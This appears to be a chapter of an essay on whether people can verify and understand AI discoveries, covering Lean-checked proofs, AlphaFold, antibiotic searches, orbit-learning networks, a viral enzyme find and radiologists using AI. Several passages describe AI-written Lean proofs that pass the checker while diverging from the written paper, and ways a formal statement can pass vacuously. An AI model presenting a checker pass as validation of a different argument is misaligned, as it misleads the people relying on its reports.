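Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or a few basic assumptions called axioms. A proof written this way is called a Lean formalisation. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, so an AI system can try thousands of bad arguments and the kernel will reject them all.

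People usually formalise arguments they already understand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" that maps every statement in the proof of a theorem about prime numbers and how the statements depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours could each volunteer to prove one statement. An AI system that writes Lean code directly doesn't have to produce such a map of the argument.

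The kernel checks only that the code proves the exact formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement expresses the problem people care about, a job that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes as crucial and still done by humans. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every zero of some function lies on a particular line, but mistypes the definition so that the function has no zeros. The formal statement is then true because there are no zeros to check, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. An author can also leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, but software can easily find both.

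### A hint about knots

AI systems can also help mathematicians reach results that people understand. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for a link between geometric and algebraic descriptions of knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops of string. Geometric descriptions include the volume of the space around the knot, while algebraic ones include the signature, a whole number that a mathematician can work out from a drawing of the knot.

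The researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, so there was probably a link to find. They then tested how much the prediction changed when they slightly altered each measurement, and three measurements mattered most. The mathematicians on the team combined these into a single new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that for every knot of the relevant kind

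|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. Several large collections of knots supported this, but the mathematicians managed to construct knots that broke it. They added another geometric quantity to the formula and proved the corrected version.

So people found an error that was not visible in the data, and could explain why the corrected statement was true. But the network was not superhuman at proving theorems; it supplied a hint, and people did the rest of the work.

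### A vortex that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call a blowup. A real fluid can't reach infinite speed, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million.

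OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that an unreleased model had found a blowup. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and produced a proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check a Lean version. The written proof is 166 pages long.

The solution is a spinning column of fluid that spirals inwards, becoming thinner, longer and faster. The fast central part shrinks in such a way that its energy stays finite even as its speed grows without limit. An outside force pushes the fluid, and much of the difficulty lies in keeping that force reasonable. The equations are a form of Newton's second law, so for any motion you can work out the force that would produce it:

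force = acceleration + momentum transfer + pressure gradient − viscosity.

A motion that reaches infinite speed would normally need an infinite force, and simply assuming such a force would prove nothing interesting. In OpenAI's solution, the terms on the right side of the equation grow without limit but cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth force, much as 1,000,003 − 1,000,000 leaves 3.

A newcomer can follow that much, but it doesn't explain how to arrange the cancellation, which is the hard part. Quanta Magazine traced the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blowups by combining infinitely many smooth layers of flow but could not keep the combined force smooth. OpenAI's short description doesn't mention layers, so it doesn't show how closely the proof follows the earlier method.

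Specialists who read the paper learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. He had been working on the same problem and was in dispute with OpenAI, but he also called one of his own AI-assisted papers "slop".

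These mathematicians nevertheless thought the proof was correct, because the Lean code had compiled. They may have been confident a little too early. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had audited the code's axioms or confirmed that its formal statement matched Clay's statement of the problem.

People also objected to the choice of problem. Clay accepts a proof of any of four statements, and the two that OpenAI claims to have proved allow an outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Critics can make this objection without understanding the proof, as long as they understand the question.

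Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. About seven weeks later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described mathematicians as still trying to follow the proof.

### When the paper and the code differ

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the proof in OpenAI's Lean code is not the same as the proof in OpenAI's paper.

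They explain the danger with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof of this that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check did not validate the original argument.

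In a research paper, too, the formal proof can differ from the written argument, because the AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues show two places where the Navier–Stokes code departs from the paper it formalizes. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean results require derivatives up to order m + 5, so they prove less. Both versions break the functions into waves and add up a bound for each wave. The paper's bounds shrink like the inverse third power of the wave's frequency, and the code's like the inverse fourth. In two dimensions such a sum is finite for any power above two, so the paper's stronger claim looks right.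 That judgment relies on a person's reading of the argument, because the cited Lean result does not establish the claim.

The other, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must be identical. The paper and the code bound the same effect of the pressure by different methods and get different formulas. The code's formula contains a quantity missing from the paper's, and the two are hard to compare.

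Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That may well be so, but then a mathematician who studies the 166-page written proof to learn why fluids can blow up is studying an argument that no software has checked. One of its lemmas could be false even though the theorem is true, and the mistake would spread if others used that lemma in their work.

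The paper also argues that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. This rules out a method that works on every text, but a particular text can still be checked carefully, as Bastounis and colleagues did for two passages. They describe their manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming, although GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to describe the mismatch in each passage when they pointed it to the right place.

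### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, but the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, where the real part is one half. If he was right, the error is as small as possible. Computers had confirmed that trillions of these zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many to check.

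On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with its AI model, Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He wrote in a footnote that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

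Several reports said the work also produced 250,000 pages. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it is best ignored.

Outsiders checked the code within a day, and together their checks covered the ways in which a Lean proof can mislead. The organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof in a joint announcement on 21 November (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own checks (described in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, 2026).

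| What could have gone wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| A step does not follow | They compiled all 175,187 files without errors and replayed the steps through Lean's kernel |
| The kernel has a bug | They ran several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof |
| The proof assumes its own conclusion | They confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
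| The files contain malicious code | They checked an inert export of the proof |
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | They used two comparison tools to confirm that it matches Mathlib's existing definition |

The last check depends on Mathlib's definition being correct, and there is good reason to trust that definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. Their project also used the surrounding definitions to prove well-known theorems about primes, which would probably have exposed a serious error.

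A few days after the joint announcement, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed that the formal statements in this proof and in a new Navier–Stokes proof, released the same day, correctly stated the original problems. The joint announcement directly contradicts this for the Riemann hypothesis, but the criticism does apply to the Navier–Stokes proof. In that proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, but they had not released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* concluded that nobody could fully check the result until they did.

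Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Sutherland's checks covered the generalised version, but the joint announcement certified only the original hypothesis.

The Riemann proof is therefore very probably correct. Maynard put his confidence at 98% or 99%. Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. By early December, Clay had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

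Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, although Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already drafted an explanation of its methods. Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage" and expected most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone found a simpler proof. This lack of understanding matters more for the Riemann hypothesis than it might for other problems, because almost everyone already believed the hypothesis and mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it would contain.

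Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford said it was outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing "Now the work on RH can begin" and comparing him to someone who takes the right book off the shelf in a library of every possible book without claiming to have written it.

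A rival proof appeared on the same day. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the 900-page draft without AI assistance, and that mathematicians were still working through it. If it is right, this proof, unlike the AI one, was understood before it was checked.

Publishing the proof before understanding it was also a choice. When Claude produced a lesser result about the zeta function earlier in the year, Anthropic had Alpöge and a colleague study the work to understand it while another employee worked with Claude to formalise it in Lean.

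In October OpenAI also claimed a result on another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists considered it, so nobody else could check the proof or learn from it.

### What people could correct without understanding

A mathematician who discards every proof that Lean's kernel rejects will discard practically every wrong proof and no correct proof that has been properly formalised. In the override formula, her h is close to 1 and her f is close to 0, even if she understands nothing about the argument. She does not need the kind of expertise that let Kellin Pelrine see the KataGo attack. Discarding a proof does not supply a better one, but the AI system can keep trying until one passes.

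People who rely on a checked proof still need to understand the question it answers. Experts could tell that OpenAI had proved the version of Navier–Stokes with an outside force, and that Alpöge had proved the usual Riemann hypothesis, because people wrote those problems and know what they mean. Stating such a problem takes a few lines, while the proof takes millions. If an AI system posed its own problem in terms it had invented, people would find it harder to tell what had been proved.

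People could also compare the paper with the code one passage at a time, which requires specialist knowledge of each passage but not of the whole proof.

But they could not improve the argument. Alpöge suspects that most of his proof is unnecessary, but he does not know which part to delete. If one of Claude's harder steps had failed the check, probably nobody could have repaired it quickly without asking Claude to try again. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper also could not say whether its method would work for other equations. On the four tests, people could correct the claim that a statement was proved, but they had made little progress on following the reasons and had barely begun to apply them.

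### Can digestion keep up?

The optimistic reply is that people can come to understand a proof after it has been checked. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, uses "digestion" to mean reorganising, simplifying and connecting a proof after people know it is correct. His blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a good example.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial functions that take several complex numbers and return equally many. If such a function is reversible near every point, inputs that are close together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that distant inputs must then give different outputs too. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three dimensions.

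Anyone with patience can check the result. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), and a short calculation shows that the function is reversible near every point. But it is surprising that the calculation works out, because by the formula Tao gives, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, and even three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

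Other mathematicians soon found a geometric reason, and Tao rewrote it in simpler terms. The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Suppose the product is

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

If a linear factor and a quadratic multiply to give (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), the linear factor could be x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3, and the product alone doesn't show which. But if you know that it was x − 1, and both factors then change very slightly so that the product is zero at 1.01, 1.99 and 3.02, you can still tell that 1.01 came from the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes to known factors, but not in general, provided that a further condition fixes the scale of the factors and keeps the linear factor's root away from the other two.

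The remaining task is to reduce this to three dimensions without losing either property. Tao can do this by calculation, but he says that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why one step works. The rest can now be explained. Unlike the original formula, the explanation also suggests what to try next, such as multiplying polynomials of other degrees.

This is quick progress from following to something like applying. But the counterexample was an easy case, since it fits on three lines and people could check it by hand. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and nobody knows how much of that a good explanation could leave out. Some correct results may have no short explanation, as the chess tablebases suggest. Tao's account explains why the counterexample works but not how Fable found it, so it would not help anyone predict what the model will find next.

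Tao has proposed a stricter standard for publication. According to *Tao's Rule of Thumb (which applies very well to software)*, he would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if it has passed a formal check. A commenter there objected that chess players accept engines' moves as the truth without being able to explain them. The comparison is fair when people only want the right answer, but mathematicians usually want the explanation as well. Tao's rule would at least stop authors from leaving others to explain their proofs.

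The rule would also slow publication greatly. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once by Understanding AI's count, or 722 manuscripts by OpenAI's. Tao's blog, What's new, lists a partial digestion of another counterexample 16 days after the one about the Jacobian conjecture. If every result took one person 16 days, 706 of them would take about 31 years. A hundred people could finish in less than four months, but few people can do this as well as Tao, and he had help from other mathematicians' explanations and a chatbot. Many of the results will also be harder to explain than a single formula.

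Nobody needs to understand all 706. Mathematicians have always left most published theorems to a few specialists, and they could start with the results whose methods look most useful. Those are hard to identify, though, if the papers don't show which ideas are new. AI systems will probably write explanations too, but these would need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's written proof, since a clear explanation may not match the argument that Lean checked.

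To measure whether people's understanding is keeping up with AI proofs, mathematicians could choose 50 of the October results at random and count, a year later, how many of them someone can give the talk that Tao describes for. A harder test would be whether that person can use the idea to prove something new without the AI system's help.

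## AI discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics

No program can check a claim about nature the way Lean checks a proof, so when an AI system predicts that a compound will kill bacteria, a chemist has to test the compound on bacteria. The result may show that the prediction was right without showing why, so scientists too can have reliable answers before they have an explanation.

Someone can predict an outcome accurately without knowing the mechanism that produces it or the law it follows. For example, a harbour master can predict tomorrow's high tide from a century of records. The mechanism is that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, which sets the sea moving, and the shape of the bay makes the rise larger or smaller. Newton's law of gravitation relates the pull to mass and distance, and it holds for Jupiter's moons as well as for ours. Newton had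 this law without a mechanism for gravity, since he couldn't say how one body pulls on another through empty space. If engineers deepen the harbour, the harbour master's predictions from the old records may be wrong, and she will expect this only if she knows something about the mechanism.

### AlphaFold and how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021), predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a blind contest in 2020, its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group. AlphaFold's public database now holds more than 200 million predictions.

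AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, so pairs that change together across species are probably neighbours. Biologists had this idea long before AlphaFold, but AlphaFold uses it far better than earlier programs did.

Biologists have learned a little about protein folding by experimenting on AlphaFold. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) withheld the related protein sequences that the network normally uses and found that it could still rank good and bad candidate structures well. They concluded that it had learned something like the energy of a structure, which is low for stable shapes, and that it needs the related sequences mainly to guide its search. But the researchers, rather than AlphaFold,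 proposed and tested this hypothesis, and it doesn't include an energy formula that anyone could use elsewhere.

AlphaFold reveals much less about how a protein chain reaches its final shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared the intermediate steps of several prediction programs, including AlphaFold, with laboratory data on real folding. The programs predicted folding pathways worse than a trivial rule that used features such as the length of the chain, and their intermediate steps did not correlate with how fast proteins fold. Biologists can therefore look up a protein's final shape, but they still have to use other methods to study how it folds and why it sometimes misfolds.

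Predicted protein shapes have helped biologists understand how proteins are related. Searches for related proteins normally look for similar sequences, but proteins can keep a similar shape after their sequences have drifted apart. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, biologists in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory used structures predicted by AlphaFold2, along with older software, to find previously unknown Cas13 enzymes and work out the history of the bacterial system these enzymes belong to.

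AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and scores below 50 often mean that the surrounding part of the chain has no fixed shape. About 58% of the amino acids in human proteins score above 70. A separate measure estimates the error in the relative positions of two parts, since a prediction can get both halves of a protein right and join them at the wrong angle. A user who understands nothing about the network can therefore avoid many of its errors by ignoring the parts of a prediction that score badly on these measures.

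However, AlphaFold gives some wrong predictions high confidence scores. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with data from X-ray experiments and found substantial errors in roughly a tenth of those with the highest confidence. The scores are even less helpful for proteins that switch between two shapes. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty et al., 2024) found that AlphaFold captured the switch in only one of seven such proteins outside its training data. AlphaFold also tended to give lower confidence scores to predicted structures that matched the experimentally determined second shape than to other predictions, so someone who relied on the scores would have discarded correct answers.

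### Two searches for new antibiotics

In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) measured whether 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a neural network on the results, then used it to score about 6,000 drugs and former drug candidates. In laboratory tests, 51 of the 99 highest-scoring compounds stopped the bacterium from growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-scoring.

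One of the 51, a compound that researchers once studied for diabetes, looked unlike known antibiotics. Stokes and colleagues named it halicin, and it treated two kinds of dangerous infection in mice. The network gave only a score, so the researchers had to work out for themselves how halicin kills bacteria. Bacteria get energy from a difference in acidity that they maintain across their membranes. From changes in the bacteria's gene activity, and from the way acidity altered the drug's potency, the researchers concluded that halicin probably disrupts this energy supply.

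In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (published online in December 2023), Wong and colleagues wanted reasons for their neural networks' predictions as well as the predictions themselves. They tested 39,312 compounds for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus* and toxicity to human cells, then trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million more compounds. For the promising compounds, an algorithm removed atoms and bonds to look for a smaller piece that the network still scored highly by itself. They called this piece a rationale and grouped compounds that shared one.

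Among the 283 compounds tested, active ones were more common in the groups with rationales. One group worked in mice against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics.

| | Halicin (2020) | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds tested for training | 2,335 | 39,312 |
| Compounds then scored | About 6,000 in the first search | About 12 million |
| What the software gave chemists | A score | Scores, and the piece of the molecule behind a high score |
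| Who worked out how the drug kills | The researchers | The researchers |

A rationale is a hypothesis in terms that chemists already use. They can look for or make other molecules containing that piece, which they couldn't do with only a score. But a rationale only identifies the part of a molecule that the network responds to, and doesn't explain what that part does to a bacterium. The network might have been responding to a quirk of the compounds in its training set, though the laboratory tests suggest that the rationales correspond to something real. The tests don't show whether studying the rationales makes chemists better at picking antibiotics without the network.

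### What experiments can correct

Stokes and colleagues found by experiment that 48 of the network's top 99 predictions were wrong, without understanding how it had made any of them. They retrained it on the results before a much larger search, in which eight of the 23 compounds they tested worked. This supports the view that scientists don't need to understand a model if they can test its output. In the override formula's terms, a reliable experiment catches nearly all the errors among the predictions it tests and rejects few correct ones.

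Models can be wrong most of the time and still be useful in this way, as long as each failure wastes few resources. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute built nearly 300 virus genomes designed by AI models, and 16 of them (about 5%) produced working viruses.

Success rates in protein design can vary too much between targets for an average to be much help in predicting the result for a new one. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of its models' designs worked across 15 targets, but the rate was as high as 90% for some targets and 0% for others.

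Experiments also catch errors only in the predictions that someone tests. In the halicin study, two of the 63 lowest-scoring compounds (about 3%) worked. If the same share of the roughly 5,900 untested compounds worked, the researchers missed nearly 190, more than three times as many as they found, though an estimate based on two compounds is very rough. Wong and colleagues tested about one in every 43,000 compounds their networks scored. Choosing those few well requires some idea of where the model goes wrong, so understanding the model is useful even when experiments are decisive.

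Overlooking a drug's dangers can kill people, so it is a more serious error than overlooking a new antibiotic. Suppose a model predicts that a drug is safe, but the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients would have about a 74% chance of producing no cases. A larger trial would cost more and delay a drug that may be safe. Tests in lab dishes and mice are also only a partial check, because many compounds that pass them later fail in people.

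Some experiments are impossible. Forecasters can compare a weather model with the next day's weather, but astronomers can't rerun the formation of the solar system with a heavier Jupiter. They can look for other evidence, such as planets around other stars. When there isn't enough of it, they need a theory they trust for cases they can't test.

### Orbits with and without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's patterns did not cover, such as the forces on a falling object.

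A program can predict orbits without being given or learning Newton's laws. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) trained an algorithm on the orbits of five planets and the dwarf planet Ceres. The algorithm learned a function that computes each new position from the two before it. It could then predict the path of a probe launched from the Earth's orbit at a higher speed.

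Two later studies tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits contained the law of gravity. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos et al., 2022) trained a network on 30 years of data on the sun, the planets and their large moons. The network represented each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. It learned a mass for each body and a force for each link by adjusting them until the predicted motions matched the data.

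The researchers then applied symbolic regression, in which a program tries out combinations of symbols and keeps short formulas that fit the numbers well. It produced

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the two bodies and G is a constant. This is Newton's law, in a form that people can write on a card and use for a new planet.

The machine found the formula, but people had supplied much of the theory around it. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, which say that forces cause acceleration and come in equal and opposite pairs. They also assumed that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction, and they already knew the correct formula. Physicists seeking an unknown law would have to judge a candidate formula by its success on new data.

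Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, supplied less theory. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, on simulated coordinates of planets moving around a sun. It predicted orbits well, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point of its path, and examined its predictions of the remaining forces. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples to predict them.

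It did badly. When Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the forces it predicted, they got formulas that bore no resemblance to Newton's law and differed between sets of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for particular tasks. Similarly, they found that networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. A network can do well at its training task of predicting the next move without keeping track of the whole board, because it only needs to know which moves are legal.

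The orbit test was a little unfair because the coordinates contain little information about a planet's mass, on which the force depends. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, since they are so much lighter than their sun, so a light planet and a heavy one that start from the same place at the same speed follow nearly the same path. This could explain why the network got the strength of the force wrong from one planet to the next. But a planet's mass is constant, so within a single orbit, a network that had learned the law should still predict a force that points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The forces the network predicted for our own solar system were also poor.

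The two studies differ in too many ways to show which kind of network is better at finding laws. But they do show that a formula extracted from an accurate network may not be a law. The same technique produced Newton's law in one case and nonsense in the other, and the researchers could tell the difference because they already knew the law.

### Does opacity matter?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about, limits what scientists can learn from the model more than its opacity does. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles from photographs can help them understand the disease even if its workings are obscure. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that guessed people's sexual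 orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but little evidence connected what the network had picked up with that theory, and examining the network's workings would not have supplied more.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this holds only for a weak sense of understanding. To explain something with a model, a scientist has to know what the model has learned. Vafa's network partly supports their view. It predicted the planets' motion very well, but a physicist who assumed it contained the law of gravity would have been wrong.

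Sullivan could answer that this is another case of link uncertainty, since nothing connected the network's rules of thumb to real forces. Vafa and colleagues also found the problem by testing the network on new tasks, without looking inside it. So opacity doesn't always stop scientists from finding out that a model lacks a theory. It is a bigger obstacle when the model has one, because someone must then extract it, as Lemos and colleagues did. Neither difficulty mattered much for halicin, because the evidence that the drug works came from tests on bacteria and mice.

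### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery that the company said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20.

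In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic preprint, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they used agents. Ordinary search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other oddities. Experts notice these oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside the gene for an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic called the combination ART. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that uses short stored sequences to guide an enzyme to its target and that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. When the virus infects a bacterium, the ART repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA. Nobody knows what these pieces do. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa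 agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that they may not even interact with the ART enzyme.

Claude's find was partly luck. Exame's *Claude descobre ferramenta inédita para modificar o DNA* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the same search ten more times, and every run missed the pattern because no agent examined that stretch of DNA. When the researchers gave the stretch to the company's four best models, they spotted the repeats at least 90% of the time. That rate fell to as low as 32% when the models had to use files and tools. People can also see the repeats fairly easily once someone points to the right place. Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's recognition of the pattern to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, which helps explain how Claude noticed the repeats but not what they are for.

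Other scientists had already found parts of the system. According to Diario TI, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* described the enzyme in one such virus and a non-coding region next to it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, makes a more serious objection. He says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matches its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified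 the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In the same report, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

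Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's evidence with Claude's, because Mestre's work is unpublished. Dated drafts could show whether he saw the pattern first. Establishing whether his drafts influenced Claude would be much harder, and Claude could also have found the pattern independently. If Mestre was first, people had recognised the system without Claude's help, and Claude's advantage was how much DNA it could examine.

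Sullivan's distinction fits the biology, which the dispute over credit doesn't affect. Biologists can see the repeats without understanding Claude, but they don't know how the repeats relate to what the virus does. They could delete the repeats and see whether the virus still infects bacteria as well as before, or purify the enzyme and test whether it copies the RNAs. Either experiment could show that ART is not a gene-editing system.

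## How doctors accept, ignore and override AI advice

A doctor usually has to accept or reject an AI diagnosis while the patient waits, and may never learn whether it was right, whereas a chemist can test an AI system's prediction on bacteria before relying on it. Studies of doctors therefore show how trained professionals respond to advice they can't easily check when they remain responsible for the decision.

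Many medical AI systems are not better than the doctors who use them. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found that programs reading chest X-rays alone caught 95% of critical findings but only 64.4% of abnormalities of every kind. In a fracture study that used CT scans to determine the correct answer, the radiologist outperformed the program. A doctor who overrides such a system may know better, so it matters in each study whether the system was more accurate than the doctors.

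### Why good predictions didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They sometimes also received an AI system's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists, so it was not superhuman.

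Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, whereas seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. Gains from the predictions in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI put the chance of a condition close to zero, and reduced it when the AI gave a middling probability or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the patient was healthy.

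Extra information shouldn't make an ideal reasoner worse, so the researchers looked for the mistake. They fitted a model in which a radiologist's final belief combines her own reading with the evidence from the AI:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × (evidence from the AI).

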